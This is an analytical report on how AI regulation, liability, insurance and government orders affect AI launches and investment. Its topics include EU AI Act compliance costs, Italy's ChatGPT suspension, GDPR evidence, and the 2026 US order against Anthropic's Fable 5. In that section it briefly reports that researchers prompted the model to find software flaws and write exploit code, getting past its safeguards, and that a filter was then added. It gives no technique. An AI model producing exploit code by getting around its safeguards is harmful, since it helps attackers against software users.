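The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Cost Analysis* (2023) put developers' compliance costs for general-purpose models trained with 10^24 to 10^26 operations at 0.07% to 1.34% of the estimated total investment in each model. The group, which was arguing for stricter rules, based these figures on the most demanding duties then under negotiation. The analysis predates the final Act and the Code of Practice.

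For a model that cost €1 billion, the highest of these percentages comes to €13.4 million, or about eight days of EU earnings in the launch example. Compliance would have to cost 11 times as much to match the €150 million cost of a three-month delay. Even if the group's estimate was too low, delay is probably a greater financial risk to a large developer than the cost of compliance.

Estimates for high-risk systems, such as hiring tools, have been more controversial. In a 2021 study for the Commission, the research institute CEPS and two consultancies estimated that compliance could add 17% to the cost of such a system. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the proposed Act, used their study to calculate that the law would cost European businesses €10.9 billion a year by 2025, and €31 billion over five years.

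CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) replied that the Center had probably applied the 17% to all AI investment, whereas the original study assumed that only 10% of AI systems would be high-risk. Correcting for this alone would cut the €31 billion to about €3 billion. The 17% also applies only to companies that do not already meet any of the requirements. CEPS was defending its own work, but its main objection is sound, since most AI systems are not high-risk under the Act.

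A fixed compliance cost can be heavy for a small company. The EU AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to have a set of internal procedures called a quality management system. CEPS estimated that a new one would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain. At the upper estimate, a recruitment software firm with revenue of €2 million could spend 20% of it in the first year, compared with 0.02% for a company with revenue of €2 billion.

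An EU official told Tech Monitor that the total of about €400,000 was a maximum, based on medical devices and companies starting from scratch. The German AI Association, which represents AI companies, later put the operating cost at about €300,000 a year, according to *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, an industry opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine. Small firms also often lack the legal expertise to work out which duties apply to them, as *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026) points out. Fixed costs therefore favour large companies, and some small ones may decide that a high-risk product is not worth making.

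All of these figures are predictions, because the high-risk rules do not apply yet, and so are the estimated savings from simplifying the rules. The European Commission's *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025) promised up to €5 billion in lower administrative costs by 2029, but that figure covers a whole package of digital measures, which the Commission was promoting.

### Why unclear rules make waiting valuable

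Uncertainty can delay an investment that would be profitable on average. Suppose a company can spend €80 million to adapt a product for the EU. The Commission will soon publish guidance that has a 50% chance of allowing the product, which would then earn €180 million. Otherwise the company will have to abandon the product.

If the company invests €80 million today, it has a 50% chance of earning €180 million, so its expected gain is €10 million. If it waits for the guidance, it gives up €30 million of those earnings but spends the €80 million only if the answer is favourable. It would then make €70 million, and a 50% chance of that is worth €35 million, so waiting is better even though investing today is profitable.

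The case for waiting depends on the company being unable to recover its investment and expecting the rules to become clear soon. A strict but clear rule can therefore cause less delay than a lenient but unclear one. Missing standards created this kind of uncertainty in the EU and led it to postpone its rules for high-risk AI. Meta cited regulatory uncertainty when it withheld an advanced model from the EU, though it may also have had other reasons.

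Competition reduces the value of waiting. If the company would lose €90 million of earnings to a rival while it waited, instead of €30 million, waiting would yield only €5 million on average and the company should invest today. Frontier developers face strong competition, so they may be less willing than a firm with a secure market to wait for guidance.

### One global product and customers' trust

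A company that sells worldwide can make one product that satisfies the strictest rules, or a separate version for each region. It will choose one product if separate versions would cost more than following the strictest rules everywhere. When EU rules spread to other countries in this way, people call it the "Brussels effect".

EU rules are likely to affect other regions most through testing. Training a separate model for each region would be extremely expensive, so a developer will usually test one model and use the results everywhere. Switching off a feature or postponing a launch in one region is much cheaper. EU testing rules could therefore make a model safer for Americans too, while rules about particular features may only mean that Europeans get those features later or not at all.

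Rules can also increase sales. A hospital cannot easily judge whether a model is safe, so it may be more willing to buy one that meets a standard it trusts. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) cites scholars, including Karin Väyrynen, who argue that the AI Act could raise public trust and give companies the legal clarity to innovate with more confidence.

Trust would have to increase sales considerably to make up for a long delay. In the launch example, a 10% rise in EU earnings would bring in an extra €5 million a month, so the company would need 30 months to recover the €150 million. Few frontier models stay on sale that long, although customers' trust could carry over to later models. Increased trust is more likely to cover the cost of rules that cause little delay.

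### How contracts move the risk

Developers and their business customers divide much of the risk by contract. A liability cap limits what one company can claim from another. Suppose a software firm pays a developer €2 million a year and agrees to cap its claims at the same amount. If a fault in the model costs the firm €20 million, it must bear €18 million itself. The cap gives the developer less reason to prevent such faults, and the software firm usually cannot fix the model.

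The cap binds only the companies that agreed to it, so it would not reduce what the developer owed a patient injured by the same fault.

An indemnity is a developer's promise to pay if someone sues the customer, so it moves risk towards the developer. For example, a publisher might sue a business for using text that a model had copied. Indemnities make customers less afraid to adopt a model, but the developer's exposure grows with its sales. *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic has disclosed indemnities with no upper limit. Anthropic's insurance also did not fully cover a $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

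### What insurers will cover

Ordinary business insurance policies have covered many AI losses because they did not mention AI, an arrangement known as "silent AI". In January 2026, however, the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard forms for US insurers, introduced optional AI exclusions. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) describes one that removes coverage for injury and damage "arising out of" generative AI from general liability policies. Lyons expects disputes over how far such exclusions reach. For example, an insurer might reject a claim over a faulty product because an engineer had used a chatbot while designing it.

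Insurers are increasingly asking state regulators for permission to use the ISO forms, a lawyer told Insurance Journal (*Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, 2026). Some go further and exclude any claim involving the use or development of AI, according to the law firm Lathrop GPM.

Insurers' main worry is that many claims could arrive at once. They rely on most of their customers not having losses at the same time, but thousands of businesses may use the same model. Lyons gives the example of a badly calibrated AI camera that approves a whole production run of defective goods, where a human inspector might have missed one. Insurers also lack reliable data on past AI losses, as EconoFact notes.

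These exclusions can affect sales without forbidding anything. According to Trout, business customers practically require a developer to have general liability and cyber insurance. Customers may also hesitate to use AI if their own policies no longer cover its mistakes.

Cyber, technology and directors' policies may still pay for certain AI losses, according to the law firm Jones Day (2026). Some British insurers now explicitly include AI in their cover, while US insurers remain focused on exclusions (Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates*). New companies are also entering the market. One is Harbor, a San Francisco start-up that wants to monitor its customers' AI agents, block bad decisions and use its own money to cover the remaining risk (Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading*, 2026). Harbor has raised $10 million, so on its own it could pay only for modest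 losses.

Monitoring addresses moral hazard, the tendency of people to take less care when someone else will pay. Insurers can also limit it by charging risky customers more, leaving part of each loss with the customer and refusing to cover companies that ignore safety standards. But they do not always do this well. Trout cites cases in which insurers underpriced policies to win business, or encouraged customers to meet requirements only superficially and hide information.

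Frontier developers have had trouble buying enough insurance. OpenAI had up to $300 million in coverage for emerging AI risks in 2025, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Eye Using Investor Funds to Settle AI Copyright Lawsuits* (2025), though another source said the true figure was much lower. OpenAI also discussed creating a "captive", an insurer it would own and fund with investors' money (PYMNTS). A captive sets money aside for claims, but the developer still bears the risk.

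Trout estimates that even the largest companies cannot buy more than about $20 billion of insurance, and ordinary policies almost always exclude warlike acts, radiological harm and failures of critical infrastructure. Anthropic has warned investors that the whole insurance industry may be unable to cover a severe AI incident. The catastrophes that the US state laws are meant to prevent are therefore largely uninsured.

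### Compulsory insurance with a cap

Nuclear liability law is one way to handle damages too large for a company to pay. International nuclear agreements make the reactor's operator liable without proof of fault and direct all claims to it, according to *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026). In the US, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps liability for a nuclear accident at the maximum insurance available to the industry, according to *Catastrophic Liability* (2025).

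Trout's *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes similar rules for frontier AI. The developer alone would be liable for a defined class of catastrophes, whether or not it was careless. It would have to carry insurance, and the law would cap its liability well above what it could pay from its own funds.

Bankruptcy already limits what a developer pays for damage, so a liability cap combined with compulsory insurance can increase what victims recover. Suppose a developer owns €5 billion and its model has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing €50 billion of damage. Without insurance, victims could recover at most €5 billion, and the developer's expected loss is €5 million a year. With a €15 billion cap and compulsory insurance up to that amount, victims could recover up to €15 billion. The developer would pay a premium of at least €15 million a year, which would fall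 if it convinced the insurer that its model had become safer.

Even then, €35 billion of the damage would fall on victims or the state, and the premium would be well below the €50 million of harm expected each year. Making only the developer liable would reduce lawsuits and keep several companies from insuring the same risk, but it would give the businesses that use the model less reason to be careful.

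Insurance terms would be harder to set for AI than for nuclear reactors. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* warns of disputes over what counts as an AI incident and how much cover each kind should require. An insurer would also have to price a risk with almost no past losses to learn from. Once a developer has published a model's weights, neither the developer nor its insurer can control how others use them.

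Trout doubts that a suitable insurer would emerge without a legal requirement. He favours a specialised insurer that covers a few major developers for catastrophic risks only, ideally a mutual owned by those developers. Each would then have a reason to check the others' safety, because it would help pay for their accidents. He would not let a developer meet the requirement with a captive of the kind OpenAI discussed. His employer could gain from compulsory insurance but might lose business to such a mutual.

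## How have rules and government orders changed AI launches so far?

Most frontier models have reached Europeans at the same time as Americans. When companies delayed or withheld AI products in the EU, most blamed privacy law, while Apple blamed competition law. The AI Act has not clearly delayed any model so far. The most abrupt interruption came in June 2026, when the US government imposed export controls on two Anthropic models three days after their launch, and Anthropic withdrew both from all its customers.

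### Products that arrived late in the EU

The table shows well-known cases. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) gives dates for ChatGPT in Italy and for Google's chatbot, Bard. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2024) describes Meta's delay and the late arrival of ChatGPT's voice mode. Not Working in EU, an anonymous website, lists the Llama model that Meta withheld. The restrictions from 2026 also affected Americans.

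| Product | When EU users had to wait | Length | Law or reason | What the authorities did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (Italy only) | March 31 to April 28, 2023 | 4 weeks | Privacy law | Italy's regulator ordered the restriction, then accepted OpenAI's changes |
| Google Bard | March to July 2023 | Nearly 4 months | Privacy law | Ireland's regulator wanted more information |
| Claude 3 Opus, web version | March to May 2024 | 71 days | Unclear | No known order |
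| Meta AI assistant | June 2024 to March 2025 | 9 months | Privacy law | Ireland's regulator asked Meta to pause training on Europeans' posts |
| Meta's Llama model for text and images | From July 2024 | Withheld | Privacy law | No known order |
| ChatGPT's advanced voice mode | September to October 2024 | About 4 weeks | The press pointed to the AI Act | No known order |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 to March 2025 | 5 months | Digital Markets Act | No known order |
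| Apple's Live Translation with AirPods | September to December 2025 | 3 months | Digital Markets Act | Apple had to make it work with rival products first, by its own account |
| Claude Mythos | From April 2026 | Limited release | Anthropic's own security concerns | The White House considered mandatory testing |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 12 to July 1, 2026 | 19 days | US export controls | The Commerce Department lifted them after Anthropic made changes |
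| GPT-5.6 | June 26 to July 9, 2026 | 13 days | A US government request | The White House cleared the launch after testing |

Of these EU cases, ChatGPT in Italy is the only one in which a regulator formally restricted a product. In the others, the companies chose to wait, sometimes after a regulator had raised concerns. A company that wants a law changed also has a reason to blame that law for a delay.

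### How common the delays are

Major technology products typically reach the EU three to five months after the US, according to Euronews (2025). Lists of famous delays also make late EU launches seem typical, because they omit products that arrived on time.

*Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a paper by the AI policy research centre GovAI, covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Of these, 11% (about 41) reached the EU later than the US or not at all. The figure for the UK was 7%.

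Meta had the highest rate, delaying or withholding about 26% of its releases in the EU. Delays became less common over time. In the first five months of 2026, the four companies did not delay or withhold any publicly released model in the EU or the UK, though they gave some specialised models only to selected organisations.

Consumers in the EU waited 71 days after the US launch for the web version of Claude 3 Opus, the highest-ranked model at the time. But developers there could build the model into their own products from the day of the US launch.

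GovAI's count has limits too. It gives a minor update the same weight as a flagship model. It covers only language models from four companies, so it leaves out Apple's features and anything smaller companies decided not to build for Europe.

In a survey by the App Association, a trade group, nearly 60% of small European technology firms said regulation had delayed their product development, according to Jones (2025), in *Europe's AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds*. Because 44% of small US firms said the same, the gap of about 16 percentage points is a better guide to the effect of being in Europe. The App Association put the average loss from delayed AI models and launches at €94,000 to €322,000 per firm each year in the EU and UK. These are estimates by firms with an interest in lighter rules.

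### Which laws caused the delays

GovAI found 68 delays and non-releases across the EU and UK, and attributed 56 of them mainly to regulation. It attributed nine mainly to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power, missing language support or an unfinished product. GovAI relied on public sources and calls its attributions tentative.

Privacy law was the main regulatory cause of changes to AI launches. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a legal basis for using personal data, and developers train models on huge amounts of text and images that contain such data. Products that handle images, audio or live video seem to have faced greater barriers than text products.

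The UK's privacy law is broadly similar to the EU's, but the UK had fewer delays. GovAI suggests this is probably because EU regulators enforced the law more aggressively and took longer to clarify how it applied to language models. If so, companies' launch decisions depend on how regulators apply a law as well as on what it requires. John Lidiard, who co-wrote the report, wants policymakers to consider delays when they design and implement AI rules, according to *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (Markeviciute, 2026).

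Apple's delays have a different cause, the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which requires a few very large platform companies to let rivals' products work with theirs. Apple held back its Apple Intelligence features from Europe in 2024, blaming "regulatory uncertainties" created by the law, according to CEPA, a think tank. In 2025 it also delayed Live Translation, which lets people use AirPods to talk across languages. Apple said it needed time to make the feature work on other companies' devices without exposing private conversations, according to MacTech (2025).

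Apple (2025) also says the Commission rejected its proposals for protecting users' locations in some other delayed features. Apple says the Commission considers it illegal to give such features to Apple users before rival products can use them. This dispute is about competition and would exist even if the AI posed no safety risk.

The evidence that the AI Act has delayed launches is much weaker. When OpenAI left the EU out of its 2024 launch of ChatGPT's advanced voice mode, the press pointed to the Act's ban on inferring people's emotions. Taylor Wessing notes that the ban covers only workplaces and education. The ban also took effect only in February 2025, months after the feature had reached the EU.

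GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed any model. But its data cover only the first ten months of the duties for general-purpose models. The AI Office could not enforce those duties until August 2026, so the data cannot show whether enforcement has delayed launches since then.

### Italy's suspension of ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority restricted ChatGPT on March 30, 2023. It objected, among other things, that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a mass scale to train its models. OpenAI blocked Italian internet addresses the next day. It had 20 days to report what it had done to comply, and risked a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide sales. The service returned on April 28, after OpenAI had added age checks and let people object to the use of their data for training.

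The restriction came without warning and for reasons unrelated to Italy's economy, so economists could use it as a natural experiment. They compared the change in Italy with the change in similar countries over the same period, a method called difference-in-differences. This method works only if, without the restriction, Italy would have changed in the same way as those countries.

Two studies of programmers reached conflicting results. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, tracked more than 36,000 users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared Italy with Austria, France and Spain over the four working days before and after ChatGPT was suspended in Italy. Experienced programmers' overall output did not change, though they did slightly less routine work such as fixing bugs. Less experienced programmers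 became about 10% more likely to record any output on the first two working days of the suspension. One possible reason is that ChatGPT often gave wrong answers in 2023 and beginners lost time correcting them.

Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, studied 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal over four months. In their data, losing ChatGPT cut productivity by 6.4%, with the largest drop among beginners. Programmers also took up fewer new programming languages. When ChatGPT returned, knowledge sharing, such as reviewing each other's code, rose by 9.6%.

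The longer study is a better guide to the effects of a lasting restriction, because programmers need more than four days to finish most projects. But a longer period also includes more unrelated events, such as national holidays. The study's measure of productivity combines new projects, code changes and proposed changes, but doesn't account for their quality.

The results also depend on what is measured. An earlier version of the shorter study, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), found that programmers' chance of releasing software fell by about 50% for two working days. In both studies, programmers could still use GitHub Copilot, an AI coding tool, or get around the block with a virtual private network. The results therefore reflect the effect of losing one AI product, which is smaller than the effect of losing them all.

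Share prices suggest a larger effect. Bertomeu and colleagues compared Italian firms with similar firms elsewhere in Europe. During the suspension, shares in the Italian firms whose work ChatGPT could most easily do or assist performed about 9% worse than shares in less exposed firms. The effect was larger for smaller and newer firms. The overall Italian stock market did not change significantly.

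The 9% figure is hard to explain by four weeks without ChatGPT. If investors value a firm at 15 years of profits, losing a whole month's profit should reduce its value by only about 0.5%. Investors may have feared longer restrictions, and the exposed firms' shares did not clearly recover in the two months after ChatGPT returned. Other news about those industries could also explain part of the fall.

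The abstract of the journal version, *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (2025), omits the 9% figure and focuses on financial analysts. Italian analysts issued fewer profit forecasts than foreign analysts who covered the same firms, and forecasts became less accurate. Analysts outside Italy could still use ChatGPT, so this comparison is less likely to reflect bad news about the firms.

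### The US order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. They share one underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the general public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to trusted partners for defensive security work.

On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it needs a licence for certain exports. The department often sends such letters to chip exporters and does not publish them, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. The June letter required a licence before any foreign national, including those in the US and those employed by Anthropic, could use either model. Anthropic could not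 reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes two legal grounds: a power to place interim controls on new technologies essential to national security, and a rule against exports that could reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

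Both grounds for the order were unusual. Commerce had not previously applied export controls to a model as such, as distinct from the weights or source code behind it. It had also said in three published opinions that using software remotely is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that the department did not already have that power. The military-intelligence rule concerns particular countries, but the licence requirement covered every foreign national, including Britons and Canadians.

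An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing that the Commerce Department had exceeded its authority. The department lifted the controls 18 days after imposing them, before any known ruling on whether they were legal.

The government was concerned that users could bypass Fable 5's safeguards. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the government's letter gave no specific details. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had prompted the model to identify several software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic found that less capable models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration code.

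If Anthropic is right, the order kept little from attackers that they could not get elsewhere. But the company had a strong interest in that conclusion, and the government has not published its evidence. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that some observers suspected the administration was punishing Anthropic for refusing to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Others thought the company had invited the order by describing its model as so dangerous. Outsiders cannot settle the question without knowing the government's reasons.

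On June 26, a second letter allowed certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5. More than 100 US companies and federal agencies regained access, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The department lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

By then Anthropic had added a filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The filter also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, which made the product slightly worse for honest users. Anthropic says CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong, which makes it harder to see why the old ones justified a recall.

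Anthropic also promised to give officials earlier access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to tell them quickly about serious ways around its safeguards. Lutnick said the department could restore the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

### The limits on GPT-5.6

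Two White House offices asked OpenAI, but did not order it, to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners. This was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that about 20 organisations got access when the preview began on June 26.

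In *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI accepted the limits as a short-term step but said this kind of process should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from users and cyber defenders. Holmberg (2026) reports in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* that the White House cleared a public release for July 9 after testing and talks with OpenAI.

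The limits were legally voluntary, but OpenAI agreed to them two weeks after the government forced its main rival, Anthropic, to withdraw a model. Bove writes, citing Politico, that Anthropic had resisted requests to withdraw the model, Fable 5, voluntarily. OpenAI therefore had good reason to think that refusing could lead to an order.

### What the suspension cost customers

The best measurement so far found that the suspension of Fable 5 had little effect on programmers. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) followed 297 GitHub users who had tried Fable 5 in its first three days and compared them with 8,908 who used Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model, and never used Fable 5. Most of the Fable 5 users switched to Opus 4.8 during the suspension.

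Hua measured the share of Fable 5 users' proposed code changes that became part of a project within seven days. The share was 1.4 percentage points higher when Fable 5 was available than during the suspension. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1.4 points lower to 4.3 points higher, so the true effect could be zero. These users also did not propose fewer changes during the suspension.

Several features of the study could hide a real cost:

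- More than 90% of these programmers' changes were already succeeding before Fable 5 appeared, which left little room for improvement.
- Programmers approved 95% of the successful changes in a sample themselves, so the measure says little about quality.
- The study does not directly measure how much time a better model saves.
- Three days was too short for most customers to build their work around Fable 5.

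The share of the group's changes that named Fable 5 fell from 82% before the suspension to about 27% after the model returned. Anthropic limited how much of their plan subscribers could spend on the model and then charged extra for it, which may explain part of the drop. It may also be that many users did not miss the model.

The suspension also affected businesses in ways that GitHub data cannot show. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised them to find every internal tool that used the models, switch it to another model, and check whether their own rules or contracts allowed the replacement. Security teams that relied on Mythos 5 probably lost more than programmers did, because Opus 4.8 was a much weaker substitute for security work. No study has yet estimated these effects or Anthropic's lost sales.

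### Delays that companies chose

Anthropic had already limited a launch without a government order. In April 2026, it gave Mythos only to selected organisations because the model was so good at finding security flaws, according to the newsletter AI Central. The restriction gave defenders time to fix software before attackers had similar tools. But CEPS (2026) objected that early access went to companies such as Amazon, Apple and Nvidia, and argued that the delay would help only if smaller defenders benefited too.

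By September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was arguing that the whole industry should slow down. According to *Who Can Say No?* (2026), Amodei promised outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access to Anthropic's systems, and OpenAI's Sam Altman made the same promise. This access could make decisions about delays better informed, but the promises did not postpone a model.

On November 30, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027. It also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. Amodei said Anthropic delayed training to improve security and alignment, and that no incident had prompted the delay.

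The training delay is more than twice as long as the June suspension, and the release pause has no fixed end. But neither takes away a product that customers already use, and Anthropic can plan its other work around them. The release pause may also protect the company commercially, since better filters would give the government less reason for another recall.

Voluntary delays do much less to slow the industry. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in its response to Amodei's post that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Smaller-scale research at Anthropic continues, and its rivals do not have to wait. Anthropic can end the delay at any time, so the delay is less reliable than a legal duty but easier to reverse if it proves unnecessary.

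### Written rules and improvised orders

The Italian and US restrictions were both sudden, and each lasted less than a month. They differed mainly in how much the authorities explained.

| | Italy and ChatGPT, 2023 | US and Fable 5, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Did the authority publish the order? | Yes | No |
| Reason given at the start | Breaches of privacy law | National security, without specific details |
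| Who lost access | Users in Italy | All customers worldwide |
| Length | 4 weeks | 19 days |
| Main changes before the return | Age checks and a right to object to training | A stricter filter and closer work with the government |

Commerce never said how serious a weakness had to be before it would act, so Anthropic's competitors could not check their own products for the same problems, as OpenAI's competitors could after reading Italy's decision. Anthropic suspects that no company can yet make a model fully resistant to such bypasses, and thinks that applying the same standard to every developer would stop nearly all new frontier models.

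Italy acted under a written law that applied to every company, but written rules can also cause long delays if nobody is sure how they apply. Meta kept its assistant out of the EU for about nine months, far longer than the US suspension, while it was unclear how the company could lawfully train on Europeans' posts.

A law can create emergency powers in advance and limit how officials use them, as the FRONTIER Act would. Such a law would address the strongest argument for improvised orders, which is that a government cannot wait years for legislation once it discovers a dangerous model. Anthropic supports a power to block unsafe releases if the process is transparent and grounded in technical facts.

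The June order also showed Europeans that their access to frontier models depends on US decisions. Sobhan reports that some European legislators called the US government's power a "kill switch". GovAI now thinks US national security concerns may be a bigger barrier to European access than regulation. The EU can clarify its privacy law or postpone parts of the AI Act, but neither would have brought Fable 5 back sooner.

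## What did earlier privacy and liability rules do to new products and investment?

The EU's privacy law, the GDPR, probably made American investors less willing to lead investments in young European technology firms, but the highest estimates of its cost are unreliable. Liability has encouraged companies to develop safer products, but in a few markets it became so expensive that suppliers left. Most of this evidence comes from start-ups, app makers and medical device companies, so only part of it applies to frontier developers.

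### Venture investment after the GDPR

The economists Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman studied the GDPR's effect on investment by comparing venture capital deals in the EU and the US from January 2014 to April 2019. After the law became enforceable on May 25, 2018, monthly deals in the EU fell by 26.1% relative to the US, according to INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021), a summary by the study's publisher. The drop was larger for firms that relied heavily on data (31%) and for early-stage deals (34%). A comparison between the EU and the rest of the world gave similar results.

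These are relative declines. Venture investment in the EU kept growing until 2021, according to Martin and von Grafenstein's *Innovation and the GDPR*, a February 2026 research review. The 26.1% is a shortfall from the growth expected from American trends.

The study's main weakness is the comparison with the US, because anything else that raised the number of US deals in 2018 and 2019 would look like an effect of the GDPR. The method also counts a deal twice if the law moved it from Europe to the US, once as a European loss and once as an American gain. Suppose each region had 100 deals a month and ten moved. Europe would have lost 10% of its deals, but with 90 deals against 110 it would appear to be 18% behind the US.

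The estimates have also changed with the data and the method. *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018) had only about four months of data from after the GDPR took effect. *Data Regulation and Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2021) separated investors by location, and *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and colleagues, 2025) focused on American investors. Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025) have since revised that last paper.

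| Version | Period | Change after the GDPR took effect |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, 2018 | July 2017 to September 2018 | 17.6% fewer weekly deals; 39.6% less money per deal |
| Published article, 2021 | January 2014 to April 2019 | 26.1% fewer monthly deals |
| Study by investor location, 2021 | 2014 to 2019 | 22.2% fewer deals with foreign investors; 12.1% fewer with investors from the same country |
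| Transatlantic study, June 2025 | 2014 to 2019 | 20.6% fewer deals led by US investors; 13.0% fewer led by EU investors, which could be chance |
| Transatlantic study, revised | 2014 to 2019 | 19.2% fewer funding rounds with US investors and no EU investors, in industries that depend on data |

The revised study has the most convincing design. It compares industries more and less exposed to data rules, as well as Europe with the US, which removes the effect of anything that hit all European start-ups equally. But its result is narrower, because it concerns American investors acting without European partners. Some American money still arrived through joint deals with EU investors. The June 2025 version found that the probability of such a deal rose by about 37%, mostly because Americans joined deals that Europeans led. The evidence that the GDPR changed who led the funding is therefore stronger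 than the evidence on how much Europe lost in total.

Investors probably retreated partly because they could not tell which products would be legal or what compliance would cost. Many start-ups depended on large platforms such as Google and Facebook, which announced how they would comply only around the date the law took effect. Investors far away had the most trouble finding out.

The law also created some business. Investment in European start-ups working on privacy and data security rose by 50%, according to IAPP's *Academic report*. But Martin and von Grafenstein think much of the new compliance software industry developed in the US.

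### Apps that left Google's store

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared around the time the GDPR took effect, and the number of new apps fell by 47.2%.

The apps that disappeared had few users and accounted for only about 3% of usage. The apps that were never launched could matter more, because developers cannot reliably predict which apps will succeed. The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40%, almost as much as the number of new apps overall. The economists estimated from these figures that consumers would eventually lose about a third of the value they get from apps.

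Janßen and colleagues acknowledge that their study has no control group. In the year after the GDPR took effect, 42.1% of apps from EU developers disappeared. In six countries outside the EU, including India and Japan, the share averaged between 37.7% and 50%. The economists conclude that the law affected developers everywhere, but the same numbers would appear if the law had little to do with the disappearances.

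Martin and von Grafenstein favour the second explanation. Google was purging low-quality apps and changing its review process at the time, and Apple's store did not lose apps on a similar scale. Europe also produced less than 18% of the Play Store's app revenue, so a European law is unlikely to have made developers abandon the store worldwide.

The fall in new apps is harder to dismiss, because the number of new apps in Apple's store also fell by about half, but a maturing market could have slowed both stores. More direct evidence comes from a survey of 650 German developers by Janßen and her colleagues. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. The survey did not include developers who had gone out of business. It suggests that the GDPR stopped some products, but does not show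 that it halved the number of new apps.

Consumers gained some privacy in return. The share of new apps that asked for at least one sensitive permission, such as access to a user's location, fell from about 50% to 44%, though part of the drop continued an earlier trend. The estimated loss to consumers does not account for this gain.

### Later evidence on the GDPR

Martin and von Grafenstein began their review expecting modest effects but concluded that the GDPR was significantly reducing innovation in Europe. Much of their case rests on surveys, including those by Bitkom, a German industry association. Each year since 2020, between 56% and 100% of the companies that responded to Bitkom said the law had caused innovation projects to fail or stopped them from starting. These responses show that the problem is common, but they don't measure its cost.

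The measured effects on established firms are much smaller. Blind, Niebel and Rammer (2022) found, using several years of data from the German innovation survey, that the GDPR increased innovation activity overall but reduced radical innovation. According to Martin and von Grafenstein, sales of products that were new only to the firm rose by 1.8%, while sales of products new to the whole market fell by 0.9%. Some of the extra activity may have been firms altering old products to comply. The data end in 2020, so they cannot show whether a small loss of radical innovation continued and built up.

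Another prominent finding is less reliable. By 2020, European customers of a global cloud-computing provider stored 26% less data than American customers, relative to earlier trends. Martin and von Grafenstein reject this as evidence of the GDPR's effect, because the gap was largest among manufacturers, which have little reason to hold more personal data than service firms. They think the faster growth of AI investment in the US better explains the gap.

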